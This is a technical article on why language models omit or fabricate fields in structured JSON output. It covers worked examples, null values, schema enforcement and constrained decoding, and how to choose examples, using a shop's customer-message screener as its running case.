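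For small models, the best evidence comes from forms and receipts. In *From Pixels to Pairs*, Anvari (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to extract every field and value from the text of 47 forms. The prompt did not name the fields, because each form had its own. Anvari ranked possible examples by structural complexity, a score that combined eight features, including the number of fields and the lengths of the values and the text. The table shows key recall, the share of the annotated field names that appeared in the output.

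| Worked examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.633 | 0.438 |
| Three simple forms | 0.579 | 0.613 |
| Three forms of middling complexity | 0.653 | 0.658 |
| Three complex forms | 0.630 | 0.641 |

Each few-shot figure is an average over four or five sets of examples. For Qwen2.5-7B, the worst set of medium-complexity examples (0.617) scored higher than the best set of simple ones (0.612), and on average the simple examples scored lower than using no examples. Perhaps the short outputs in the simple examples led the model to end its own output early. But the simple forms also had shorter values and less text, so the number of fields may not be the cause. If more fields in the examples always led to more fields in the output, the complex forms should have scored highest, but they didn't.

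Complete examples can help a lot when the fields stay the same. Anvari's prompt for receipts named four fields (company, address, date and total), and Llama-3-8B's key recall rose from 0.654 with no examples to 0.998 with one. However, the scoring treated unreadable JSON as an empty output and an unrecognised field name as a missing field, so some of the gain may have come from better formatting rather than from the model including fields it would otherwise have omitted.

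### How often fields go missing anyway

Models also omit fields when no example has led them to. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared their JSON with a reference answer. It measured completeness by path recall, the share of value positions in the reference answer that also exist in the output, whether or not the values are correct. Across 5,000 text records, the models' path recall ranged from 0.853 to 0.996.

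Singh and colleagues set path recall to zero for any output that fails to parse or violates the schema, so the lowest score does not mean that the model left out 15% of the fields. That model, GPT-OSS-20B, produced unparseable JSON for 659 of the 5,000 records, or 13.2%. Dividing each model's path recall by its share of valid outputs gives its average recall on the valid outputs alone.

| Model | Path recall | Share of valid outputs | Path recall in valid outputs |
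|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Schematron-8B | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.994 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.994 |

The differences almost disappear, but the last column is also biased because it excludes invalid outputs. An output that lacks a required field is invalid, and most fields in the benchmark are required. The omissions left in that column are therefore mainly missing optional fields and lists that are too short. The true rate of field omission on these texts lies somewhere between the two recall columns, and the published averages are not enough to narrow that range.

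Long inputs make omissions more common. On meeting transcripts, which average about 7,400 tokens, path recall in valid outputs falls to 0.92 for Schematron-8B and 0.91 for Ministral-3-14B.

These figures all come from prompts that contained a schema but no worked examples, so they can't show that examples cause omissions. They do give a rough idea of how often a model drops fields for other reasons. A developer who finds `safety_concern` missing from one output in a hundred has no reason yet to blame the examples.

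Complete examples don't guarantee a complete output either. *Factors affecting the in-context learning abilities of LLMs for dialogue state tracking* (Hegde, Kesiraju and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models track a customer's requirements during a conversation about taxis, restaurants and similar bookings. Its illustration of the prompt shows every field for the relevant service, with "not mentioned" wherever the customer had given no value. OLMo-7B-Instruct had a recall of 78.3% when the software supplied each field name and the model wrote only the value. Recall fell to 53.3% when the model also had to write the names, while precision (the share of the values it gave that were correct) rose slightly, from 67.8% to 69.2%. Since precision did not fall, the model probably left out many fields instead of filling them wrongly, although malformed outputs could have had the same effect.

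The number of fields can matter too. In *HUGO-CS*, Price, Miller and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini to extract experiments from papers about cold spraying, a way of building up metal parts from powder. The schema had 144 fields, and the prompt included detailed definitions and one abridged example. Some outputs omitted fields instead of returning them empty. The abridged example might have encouraged this, but so might the length of the schema or the lack of information in the papers. Price and colleagues did not try a full example for comparison.

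### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Testing the shop's problem on models that fit on one graphics card would take little compute. The test needs prompts that are identical except for whether the example outputs include `safety_concern`.

1. Write 400 new customer messages, half of which report a hazard.
2. Prepare one prompt without examples and two prompts with the shop's three example messages. Omit `safety_concern` from all three outputs in one prompt, and write it as null in the other.
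3. Make two more prompts by adding a fourth example, in which a customer reports a hazard, to the version that omits the field. Fill the field for that customer in one prompt and leave it out in the other.
4. Run all five prompts on several instruction-tuned small models, with the correct chat templates and identical instructions.
5. For each output, record whether the field is missing, null or filled, and whether a filled value is right. Also record the probabilities of the comma and the brace after the order number.

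If three harmless examples without the field reduce its recall compared with the prompt that has no examples, the model is behaving as if it copies the format of the examples. If recall falls only when the fourth example ignores a hazard, the model is behaving as if it infers from that example that hazards don't need to be reported. If recall stays the same throughout, something other than the examples is causing the omission. The comparison between the two four-example prompts is the best controlled, because they are identical except for one field in one output.

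Measuring the probabilities in the last step would reveal an effect too small to change many outputs. If the software always picks the most likely token, a model whose probability of writing a brace rises from 1% to 30% may still write a comma every time, but it would be much closer to leaving out the field on the next ambiguous message.

Two hundred hazard messages would be enough to detect a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, a difference of nearly three times the standard error. The test should use perhaps ten sets of example messages, because in Anvari's work key recall for Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 0.617 to 0.693 across sets of the same medium complexity. It should also be repeated with `order_number` as the missing field, in case models find hazards unusually easy or hard to notice.

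The scoring has to distinguish a missing field from an explicit null, as Ferguson and colleagues do, but some benchmarks score them the same. One is *ExtractBench: A Benchmark for Schema-Guided Enterprise Document Extraction* (2026), which shares its name with Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark. Under that rule, a model's score would not change if it switched from omitting `safety_concern` to writing it as null.

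### Filling the field at least once

A developer can repair the prompt without waiting for the experiment. The most obvious way is to add an example in which a customer reports a hazard and the output records it. At least one example then has a comma after the order number and shows the model what the hazard value should look like.

*Prompt-Time Symbolic Knowledge Capture with Large Language Models* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It describes a system that turns users' remarks into facts with a subject, a relation and an object. After repeated rounds of writing and testing prompts, the paper concludes that every relation in the system's fixed set needed an example. Birthdays needed several phrasings, such as "I was born in 1979" and "My birthday is in November". This is practical experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it suggests that one example about a melted plug may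 not prepare a model for every way of describing a hazard.

In the calculations above, adding a fourth example with the field filled resolves the ambiguity for a reasoner but raises a copier's expected rate only from 0.50 to 0.56. Filling the field in every example would help the copier more, but it would also encourage fabrication. If every customer in the prompt reports a hazard, the model has no example of how to handle a harmless message.

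*Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* describes a similar case. GPT-3 had to classify the interaction between two drugs as one of four kinds or "none". The researchers drew its examples from a set with equal numbers of all five answers, although "none" was by far the most common answer in the real data. GPT-3 rarely answered "none", and its precision was only 9.6%. The mix of examples may not fully explain this, since the researchers also found that the model relied on superficial cues in the sentences.

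### Null or absent

The second repair is to write `"safety_concern": null` in the three existing outputs. A comma then always follows the order number, and the closing brace comes only after the fourth field. For a model that counts, the expected rate of writing the field rises to 7/8, or about 0.88.

Using null also makes mistakes easier to find. If the examples leave out a field whenever it doesn't apply, a missing field in the output can mean that there was nothing to report or that the model overlooked it. Price and colleagues had this problem. They could fill some missing fields automatically, for instance when the model had recorded that an optional process did not take place and had left out its settings. They also used a program to match misspelled field names to the right ones, but people still had to go back to 40 papers. If every example includes the field, the program that receives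 the output can treat a missing field as an error.

Writing the name may also improve the answer. Once the model has written `"safety_concern":`, the next token has to begin a value, and the field's name is in the text just before it. Recall rose 25 points when Hegde and colleagues supplied the names, which suggests that this can matter a lot, although their software wrote the names, so the model could not leave them out.

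The model may copy the null. Three examples with null and none with a filled value would fit the rule "always write null" just as well as the rule the shop wants. For the kettle, the model would then produce a complete object with the wrong value, which is harder to notice than a missing field. GPT-3's empty lists are direct evidence of this risk, since adding one more correct but empty answer made the model more likely to miss real diseases.

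Hegde and colleagues' results may show the same effect in smaller models. As they raised the limit on examples from one to ten, OLMo-7B-Instruct's recall fell from 82.3% to 79.3%, while its precision rose from 66.5% to 73.2%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's recall also fell and its precision also rose. The extra examples added more fields marked "not mentioned", which could have made the models more reluctant to give a value. But those examples were also less similar to the test conversation, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's recall did not change.

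A set of examples therefore needs both null and filled values. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends varying examples in this way and including some missing information, reasoning that prompts with uniformly complete examples fail on messy text. It says only that the benefit "may" occur. Including nulls also makes examples longer. One extra field adds only a few tokens to each of the shop's examples, but in a schema with 144 fields, most of each example could be nulls.

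### Stating the rule in words

The third repair is an instruction such as "Always write all four fields. If the customer reports no hazard, write null for `safety_concern`." It takes one or two lines and applies to every kind of hazard, including those not in the examples. It also removes the ambiguity that causes problems for a reasoner, because it specifies what to write when there is no concern.

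Examples can override a written instruction, as Krishna Kumar's swapped labels often did. Price and colleagues gave a more capable model detailed extraction rules and still received incomplete objects.

A rule that requires every field can also lead the model to invent values. Usman (2026) found in *PhantomFill* that this happens often, which is a reason to mention null in the same sentence as the requirement.

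The repairs work best together, because each makes up for a weakness in the others. The shop could keep its three customer examples, add a fourth and put the rule above them.

| Customer's message | End of the repaired output |
|---|---|
| You charged me twice for order 40317. | `"order_number": "40317", "safety_concern": null}` |
| Do your kettles come in green? | `"order_number": null, "safety_concern": null}` |
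| Order 40988 should have come on Monday and I fly out tonight. | `"order_number": "40988", "safety_concern": null}` |
| The plug on the toaster from order 40552 melted. | `"order_number": "40552", "safety_concern": "melted plug"}` |

The third customer's message is urgent but harmless, so the examples don't suggest that every urgent message needs a safety concern.

### When the model copies the value too

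The repaired prompt contains one phrase that describes a hazard, "melted plug", and a model may copy it into the wrong output. The output for the customer with the kettle could then contain `"safety_concern": "melted plug"`. This is less harmful than no warning, because the message still reaches the safety team, but the same phrase in the output for a question about green kettles would be a fabrication. Copying an order number could be worse, since it might attach one customer's complaint to another customer's account.

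Repetition probably increases the risk, since Liu's models copied a nonsense label most strongly when every example had the same one. If the shop adds a second hazard, it should use a different product and phrase. The values should also look different from one another, so that the examples show a kind of answer rather than a fixed expression.

Software can catch some values that the model copies from the examples. An order number should appear verbatim in the customer's message, so a program can search for it there and reject the output if it is missing. *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* used a similar filter to discard any disease that did not occur in the sentence. The filter could not recover what the model should have written. Without a setting that steered GPT-3's choice of tokens, recall fell from 50.9% to 31.3%, because the model produced diseases from outside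 the sentence instead of those in it. The paper does not report how many of the outside diseases came from the examples.

A free-text field is harder to check, because "electric shock" can be a fair summary of a message that uses neither word. The shop can instead compare each `safety_concern` with the phrases in its own examples and send exact matches to a person. If melted plugs are a common problem with its toasters, most of those matches will be false alarms, but the check takes very little effort, and a sudden run of "melted plug" for messages about kettles would be easy to spot.

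## What schemas and constrained decoding fix, and what they do not

The shop's repaired prompt makes a closing brace after `order_number` less likely but does not prevent it. Software can prevent it by enforcing a schema while the model generates its output. Many teams instead paste the schema into the prompt, let the model generate freely and check the output afterwards.

### A schema in the prompt

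*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested this arrangement on nine hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The schemas came from Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared fields, types and limits. For each question, the model first listed the people, places and organisations involved, then gathered facts about them, and finally wrote an answer. At each step, the system prompt gave the schema for that step and told the model to return only JSON, without the code fences that usually surround it. When an output failed the check, the software sent back the error message, and the model had up to three more tries.

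Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed.

| Visible problem | Failures |
|---|---|
| JSON inside code fences | 681 |
| Text or list outside its length limits | 263 |
| Identifier in the wrong form | 126 |
| Anything else | 56 |

None of these failures was labelled "missing field", although every field was required. But the fences hid other errors. When Verma removed the fences, only 48.0% of the 681 outputs passed the check. Of the rest, 327 broke a length limit, 26 had a malformed identifier, and one lacked a field. Each failure was labelled only with its most frequent error, so a few more missing fields may have gone uncounted. Even so, these models very rarely dropped a required field when they had the full schema and no misleading example. This result may not hold for small models. Most of the failures (878) came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and nearly all of those were fences or length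 violations.

Fences also made the retries less useful. The error message for a fenced output reports only that the JSON can't be parsed, so the model isn't told that a field is too long. Verma found this problem in 354 of 1,101 retry messages. Stripping the fences before checking would reveal the real error, though Verma did not test whether this improves the retries.

In one variant of the prompt, tested only on Haiku 4.5, Verma added a correct example, `{"example_field": "example_value", "count": 3}`, and an incorrect one, the same object inside code fences. Fenced outputs fell from 49.0% to 25.0% of attempts, and the failure rate fell from 64.9% to 50.0%. Visible length errors rose from 14.4% to 22.7%, probably because fewer were hidden by fences. Including hidden errors, the rate barely changed, from 37.8% without the examples to 36.9% with them. Verma ran the variant later and on fewer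 questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Neither field in that example belonged to the real schema. If Haiku had treated them as the complete set, its outputs would have failed for missing fields. Instead, the 88 failures were 44 fenced outputs, 40 length errors and 4 malformed identifiers. The model seems to have learned something about the format from the example without adopting its fields. However, a name like `example_field` is obviously a placeholder. The shop's examples look like finished outputs, so a model may be more likely to copy their fields.

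### Small models that return the schema itself

Very small models can fail in a more basic way. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,777 filled-in US government forms, almost every one with its own schema. The prompt included instructions to write null for any field the model couldn't find and to return extracted values, "not the schema itself", but no worked examples. The score was the share of fields with exactly the right value.

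Several models with 2 billion parameters or fewer returned the schema anyway, or wrapped the right values in pieces of it. Qwen3-VL 2B scored 34.2% overall but 91.5% on the forms where its output had the proper structure, so it could usually read the form. The trigger was `$defs`, which lets a schema define a group of fields once and refer to it elsewhere. The affected models got the structure wrong in 2 to 3% of outputs when the schema was flat, compared with 68 to 69% when it used `$defs`. When Barzelay and colleagues replaced each reference with the full definition, Qwen3-VL 2B's score on the forms whose schemas had used `$defs` rose from 27.4% to 91.8%.

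Pydantic uses `$defs` by default for nested objects, so a developer can cause this problem without writing `$defs` by hand. The shop's four fields are flat and don't need it.

Two other models, both from the h2oVL family, received a JSON template to fill in instead of a schema. They never returned a schema, but the version with 800 million parameters left 52% of fields empty, and the 2-billion version left 27% empty. Accuracy was lowest on fields near the end. In the smaller version, it was 2.1 times as high on the first quarter of the fields as on the last quarter. This is another reason to be wary of putting a safety field last, although the forms had a median of 11 fields and the shop's output has only four.

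Size alone does not explain these failures, because a 2-billion-parameter model can learn to fill in a form. NuExtract 2.0, a model of that size fine-tuned for extraction, scored 90.8% and never returned the schema, while the model it was built on scored 9.7%. Some of the difference may come from the prompt, because NuExtract used its own published format.

Barzelay and colleagues had also turned on a setting that asks for valid JSON, but it could not stop a model from returning the schema, because a JSON schema is valid JSON. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* distinguishes its older JSON mode, which ensures only that the output is valid JSON, from its newer mode, which also makes the output follow the developer's schema.

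### Masking the tokens that break the schema

The usual way to enforce a schema is constrained decoding. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue the output without breaking the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to one. If *p*(*v*) is the model's own probability for token *v*, the new probability is

q(v) = p(v) / Z if the schema allows v, and 0 if it does not,

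where Z is the total probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens.

Suppose the shop's model has just written the order number in its output about the kettle. The probabilities in the first column are invented, and the comma and the brace are treated as separate tokens.

| Next token | No constraint | `safety_concern` optional | `safety_concern` required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brace | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0 |
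| Comma | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

If the field is optional, both the comma and the brace are legal, so Z is 0.95. The model is still most likely to close the object, and the constraint makes the brace slightly more probable. If the field is required, only the comma is legal, so Z is 0.25 and the comma's probability becomes 0.25/0.25 = 1.

After the comma, the model writes `safety_concern` and must give it a value. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to reporting the shock and 0.4 to null. The chance of a warning is then 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 without a constraint, about 0.16 if the field is optional, and 0.6 if it is required. Requiring the field quadruples the chance of a warning, but in the other 40% of cases the field is present with the wrong value, null. If the worked examples make null more likely, requiring the field does not correct that.

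Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot make the right answer less likely, on two conditions. The prompt must stay the same, and the schema must allow the right answer. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token in the right answer is allowed, masking divides each probability by that step's Z, so

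P(right answer, constrained) = P(right answer, unconstrained) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where T is the number of tokens. No Z is greater than 1, so the result can't be lower than before. In the kettle example, the product is 0.25 and the probability rises from 0.15 to 0.6. The proof covers random sampling. If the software always takes the most likely token, masking can't spoil an answer that was already right, because each of its tokens was already the most likely and remains allowed.

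Nguyen and colleagues also compared constrained decoding with free generation on arithmetic and letter puzzles, using open models mostly between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. With the same prompt and output format, constrained decoding consistently did as well or better. They argue that earlier reports of lower accuracy came mainly from comparing different prompts and formats.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) is the most direct test on small models. It tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 structured tasks. Without constraints, each model produced valid output on 11 to 14 of the tasks. With either of two open-source tools, Outlines and XGrammar, every output was valid. The content often improved too, and Llama-3.2-1B's score on Chavan's measure of content accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.986 with XGrammar. Some of the gain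 came from simple repairs, such as forcing a price to be a number instead of text. The set of tasks is small, and Chavan also cites a study in which constrained decoding made models of 7 to 9 billion parameters slower and less accurate on maths problems.

### What a legal closing brace can hide

One of Chavan's tasks asked for two actions, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search, with or without constraints. The schema required at least one action, so the shorter list was valid. Llama-3.2-1B with XGrammar wrote both actions and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

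In a larger experiment, a model left content out because the grammar let it stop early. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 48 delivery records belonging to two companies and asked for them as nested JSON. The input contained all the information, so the models only had to arrange it. In one layout, Gemma 4 12B closed a container too early in 14 of 24 unconstrained outputs and then wrote the remaining records in the wrong place.

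The researchers next enforced a grammar that fixed the nesting and the field names but not the number of companies. The model could no longer put records in the wrong place, but 13 of those 14 outputs now ended after the first company and lost the other company's 24 records. In a second layout, 23 of 24 outputs lost a company. When the grammar required exactly two companies, all 48 outputs were correct.

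This result supports the comma-or-brace account of the shop's missing field, although here the missing items were whole groups of records and no worked example had left them out. Enforcement can also make an error harder to notice. The free output still contained the misplaced records, so a program could have found them, but the constrained output was valid and missing half the records. Another model in the experiment, Ministral 3 8B, never lost a company and was correct on every output with the looser grammar, so the risk varies between models.

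Some services don't allow optional fields when they enforce a schema. OpenAI's strict mode, for example, requires every field, and OpenAI says developers need not worry about a model leaving out a required one. Users on the company's forum discuss the usual workaround, letting a field's value be null, in *Clarity on "Optional" Parameters in Structured Outputs*. Requiring every field probably helps a screener, because it removes the option to leave one out.

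Enforcement can fail on very complex schemas. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their PDF tests with the providers' enforced modes, overall validity went down. Each provider supported only part of the JSON Schema standard and rejected some schemas. No output for a 369-field financial schema was valid in either mode. In free generation, a model that has trouble with one part of a schema can skip it and still return the rest.

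### Required fields with no true answer

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues assumes that the schema allows the right answer. In *PhantomFill*, Usman examined what happens when it doesn't. The inputs included 40 social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies (12,400 likes and 870 replies, for instance) but not the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting, which nobody could know from the post.

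Thirteen models answered in three formats: ordinary prose, JSON in which every field accepted either `insufficient_evidence` or null, and JSON with required fields that accepted neither. The required fields included a sentiment from a fixed list, a list of themes with a minimum length, and a representative quotation. The table shows how often some of the models made up an answer.

| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON without one |
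|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |

When the required JSON format had no option to decline, ten of the thirteen models fabricated answers every time. The three exceptions were Claude models: Haiku 4.5 refused in prose in all 40 trials, Opus 4.8 refused in most, and Sonnet 4.6 fabricated answers in 90%. A prose refusal is honest, but a program that expects JSON will treat it as a failure.

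Usman concludes that the form itself causes the fabrication. The evidence is strong for GPT-5.5, whose fabrication rate rose from 2% to 100% when only the format changed, but much weaker for small models. All nine open models fabricated in at least 65% of trials even in prose, and six did so in more than 90%, which left little room for the required fields to raise the rate. Small differences between the formats are also less reliable because a language model judged the prose answers while a program scored the JSON.

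The middle format, whose schema includes an honest answer, is more informative for a developer. GPT-5.5 always chose that answer, but the nine open models usually did not. Gemma 4 26B chose it most often among them, in 40% of trials. Every open model with 14 billion parameters or fewer fabricated an answer in at least 92% of trials.

Usman then enforced the schema with constrained decoding on five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The result for the version without an option to decline was almost inevitable, because the decoder blocked any honest value for sentiment. The other version allowed `insufficient_evidence` and null, but in about 200 trials the models never used them for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. They did write `insufficient_evidence` 12 times for a fourth field, on how controversial the post was. Usman takes this as a sign that the models recognized the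 option but avoided it where using it would have meant giving no answer. But all 12 cases came from two of the five models, so there is no sign that the other three recognized the option.

Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. A similar instruction had cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task that used prose output. With required fields and no permitted way to report missing data, the instruction made no difference to four of the six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by writing null in every field, which the schema did not allow, and Opus 4.8 had mostly refused even without the instruction. With only ten trials per model, the test could have missed a modest benefit, since ten fabrications in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. Phi-4's change is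 too large to be chance.

The type of field also matters. In a second test, four hosted models filled in support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment, which it had to choose from a fixed list, in all 20 tickets. It never invented a quotation, because that field took free text and the model could write that no quote was available. The shop's `category` field has the same weakness as the sentiment field, since the model would have to file a question about job vacancies under billing, delivery or product.

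### Minimum lengths

Requiring a minimum number of items in a list creates a similar pressure. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested eight open models with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters on 558 real documents with a known number of items to extract, such as the requests in an email. When a document held fewer items than the minimum, models often padded the list. For an email with one request, where the schema required at least three, Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, another sentence from the email and "Thanks, Alan".

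| Minimum of 3 or 5 items | Lists with too many items |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| In the prompt's schema only | 55.4% |
| Enforced by constrained decoding | 90.1% |
| Enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

Most of the padding was text from the document, so about half of it would pass a check that every item occurs in the source. Similarly, the shop's search for the order number in the customer's message would catch an invented number but not a postcode or phone number that the model had copied into the field.

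The "N/A" option helped more here than Usman's way out did. On documents with nothing to extract, enforcing a minimum of one item led to at least one false item in 82.4% of outputs. Allowing "N/A" reduced this to 30.0%, slightly below the rate with no minimum. One possible reason is that the prompt also included an instruction to use "N/A" when the information wasn't available. However, the average includes several larger models. With minimums of three and five, the two smallest models rarely used "N/A" and still padded more than 80% of their lists.

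### Field names as instructions

Constrained decoding also makes the model write a particular field name before each value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested whether the wording of that name affects the answer. Seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters solved maths problems and returned JSON with two fields, one for the working and one for the answer. The name of the first field was either `steps` or a full-sentence instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all reasoning.

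The prompt described the schema and the decoder enforced it, so Le could put the longer name in the prompt, in the decoder's schema, or in both. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for four of the models.

| Model | `steps` in both | Long name in the decoder only | Long name in the prompt only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 15.4% | 13.7% | 23.7% |
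| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 77.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |

Changing only the name that the decoder enforced raised accuracy in five of the seven models and lowered it in two. The losses may come from a mismatch, because the prompt specified one name and the decoder enforced another. A developer would normally use the same name in both places. Between the first and last columns, where the names match, accuracy rose by 3 to 14 points in six of the seven models. On a harder set of problems, most of the differences were too small to be sure of.

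The experiment involved reasoning and two required fields, so it doesn't show how the shop should name a field for hazards. A small model might report only what the customer mentions if the field is called `reported_hazard`, but look for other risks if it is called `safety_concern`. The shop would need to test this on its own messages. A developer can more easily avoid mismatched names by updating the instructions and every worked example when renaming a field in the schema. Otherwise, the decoder will force the model to write a name that contradicts its examples.

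### Choosing what to require

The shop should require all four fields, because the decoder prevents a field from being omitted only if it is required. Each field also needs to allow a truthful value for every message that might arrive.

| Field | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `category` | Required, with "other" added to the list | Some messages are about none of the three subjects |
| `urgency` | Required, never null | "Normal" is a truthful answer when nothing is urgent |
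| `order_number` | Required, may be null | Many customers don't give a number |
| `safety_concern` | Required, may be null | A missing field would look the same as no hazard |

Usman's results suggest that putting "other" in the schema is not enough for a small model. The instructions should also explain when to use it, and at least one worked example should show it. No one has tested whether such an example would make small models choose an option like "other" more often, but Liu's work on labels gives some reason to expect it. If a field with a fixed list of values may also be null, the list must include null, because under the JSON Schema standard, allowing null as a type has no effect otherwise.

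Optional fields make more sense in a schema with dozens or hundreds of fields, most of them empty for any one document. The shop could accept occasionally losing a customer's preferred delivery window, for example, to save space. A field should stay required if somebody will act on its absence. Lists should have no minimum length unless every document contains at least that many items.

Some hosted services and older software can't enforce a schema, so the shop would have to check each output and ask again when a field is missing. The wording of the second request matters. When Barali and Paudel sent too-short lists back to Qwen3.5-9B with only the validation error, the share of those lists with too many items rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. Similarly, a retry message that says only that `safety_concern` is missing could lead a model to invent a hazard, so the message should repeat that null is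 allowed.

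## Choosing which examples to show

The shop's schema now requires all four fields, and its instructions explain when to write null. The shop still has to decide which customer messages to use as worked examples. It may have thousands in its records, but the prompt has room for only a handful.

Most research on this choice assumes that software picks a few examples for each new input from a large labelled pool. Four rules for picking them are common.

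| Rule | What it favours | What it might pick for the message about the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Examples that resemble the new input | Other complaints about kettles and electric shocks |
| Diversity | Examples that differ from one another | A faulty kettle, a late parcel and a double charge |
| Label balance | Equal numbers of each label | One billing, one delivery and one product message |
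| Coverage | A set that together shows everything the output may need | At least one message with a hazard and one with an order number |

Software usually measures similarity by counting shared words, with extra weight for rare ones, or by comparing numerical representations of the texts. To choose diverse examples, researchers often use a determinantal point process, a probability model that gives higher probability to sets of examples that are relevant to the input but unlike each other.

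Choosing examples similar to the request works well when the output is a single label. *Meta-Sel* (Wang and Jia, 2026) compared 12 ways of choosing examples on four collections of short user requests, with five examples for each request and five open models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. One collection, Banking77, sorts bank customers' questions into 77 kinds. Average accuracy there was 53.6% with random examples, 60.5% with diverse ones and 86.3% with the paper's own method, which ranks examples almost entirely by the words they share with the request. On Qwen3-8B, ranking by shared words alone gave 91.9% accuracy, and the full method gave 92.3%.

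Choosing similar examples helped the weakest model most. Llama2-7B went from 2.1% with random examples to 81.1% with similar ones, while gpt-oss-20b, the largest model, went from 83.9% to 92.3%. Part of the reason is probably that similar examples include the right label far more often, so a weak model can copy it. If all 77 labels were equally common, five random examples would include the right one only about 6% of the time.

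Choosing examples by shared words can also lower accuracy. On CLINC150, which has 150 labels, gpt-oss-20b scored 91.6% with random examples and 84.6% with examples chosen by shared words. Wang and Jia suggest that requests such as "set a reminder" and "set a timer" look alike but have different labels.

### One set for every message

A developer who writes the system prompt once can't pick examples by similarity to the query, because the queries haven't arrived yet. The same examples will come before the message from the customer with the kettle and before a question about green kettles, so the developer has to choose one small set that works for all of them.

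Using the same examples for every query can seriously hurt performance. In *UCS*, Xin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared methods that pick ten examples for each query with VoteK, which picks one set for the whole dataset. On Banking77, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.8% with the fixed set and 83.1% with a diverse set chosen for each query.

The shop should lose much less by using a fixed set of examples. The loss on Banking77 comes mainly from missing labels. Ten examples can show at most ten of its 77 labels, so for most queries the right label isn't among them. The shop's screener has only a few categories, and three or four examples can show them all. But nobody has measured the gap on a task this small.

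The developer also knows from the schema what the outputs may contain, whereas a retrieval program has to predict it. Coverage is therefore the most natural of the four rules for a fixed prompt. The best evidence for it on structured output comes from a method that had to make this prediction.

### Covering the parts of a program

In *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022) worked on semantic parsing, which turns a request into a formal program. For "Can you make a meeting with David Lax's reports?", the model has to write a program that finds the people who report to David Lax and creates an event with them as guests. The pool of examples might contain many programs that create events and many that look up staff, but few that do both.

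Picking by similarity tends to fill the prompt with near-copies of one kind. The researchers' method, Cover-LS, instead looks for a set that contains all the pieces. The LS stands for "local structures", which are connected parts of a program, such as a function together with its argument. The method works as follows:

1. A helper model, which the researchers trained on the pool, drafts one or more programs for the new request. Placeholders replace names and numbers in the drafts.
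2. The software breaks the drafts into local structures and sorts them from largest to smallest.
3. It takes the first structure and finds all the examples in the pool that contain it. From these it adds the one most similar to the request.
4. It crosses off every structure that the new example contains, and removes from the pool any example whose program has the same template.
5. It moves to the next structure still on the list and repeats. If the list runs out before the prompt is full, it starts the list again.
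6. It puts the chosen examples in order, with the one most similar to the request last.

The draft doesn't have to be right as a whole. It only has to contain most of the right pieces.

Levy and colleagues tested the method with Codex, a large OpenAI model for writing code, and 24 examples per request. In one dataset, SMCalFlow-CS, every test request combined staff and events, while the pool contained only 32, 8 or 0 such requests. The table shows the percentage of programs that were exactly right, from 100 test requests and three random seeds.

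| Combined requests in the pool | Similar examples | Diverse examples | Examples covering the request's words | Cover-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50.3 | 59.7 | 69.7 | 73.5 |
| 8 | 34.0 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| 0 | 17.0 | 34.7 | 35.3 | 0.3 |

With 32 combined requests in the pool, Cover-LS beat similarity by 23 points. The gap was nearly the same on the full test set, 75.1% against 49.6%. In the tests that varied the number of examples, four chosen by Cover-LS did about as well on average as 24 chosen by similarity.

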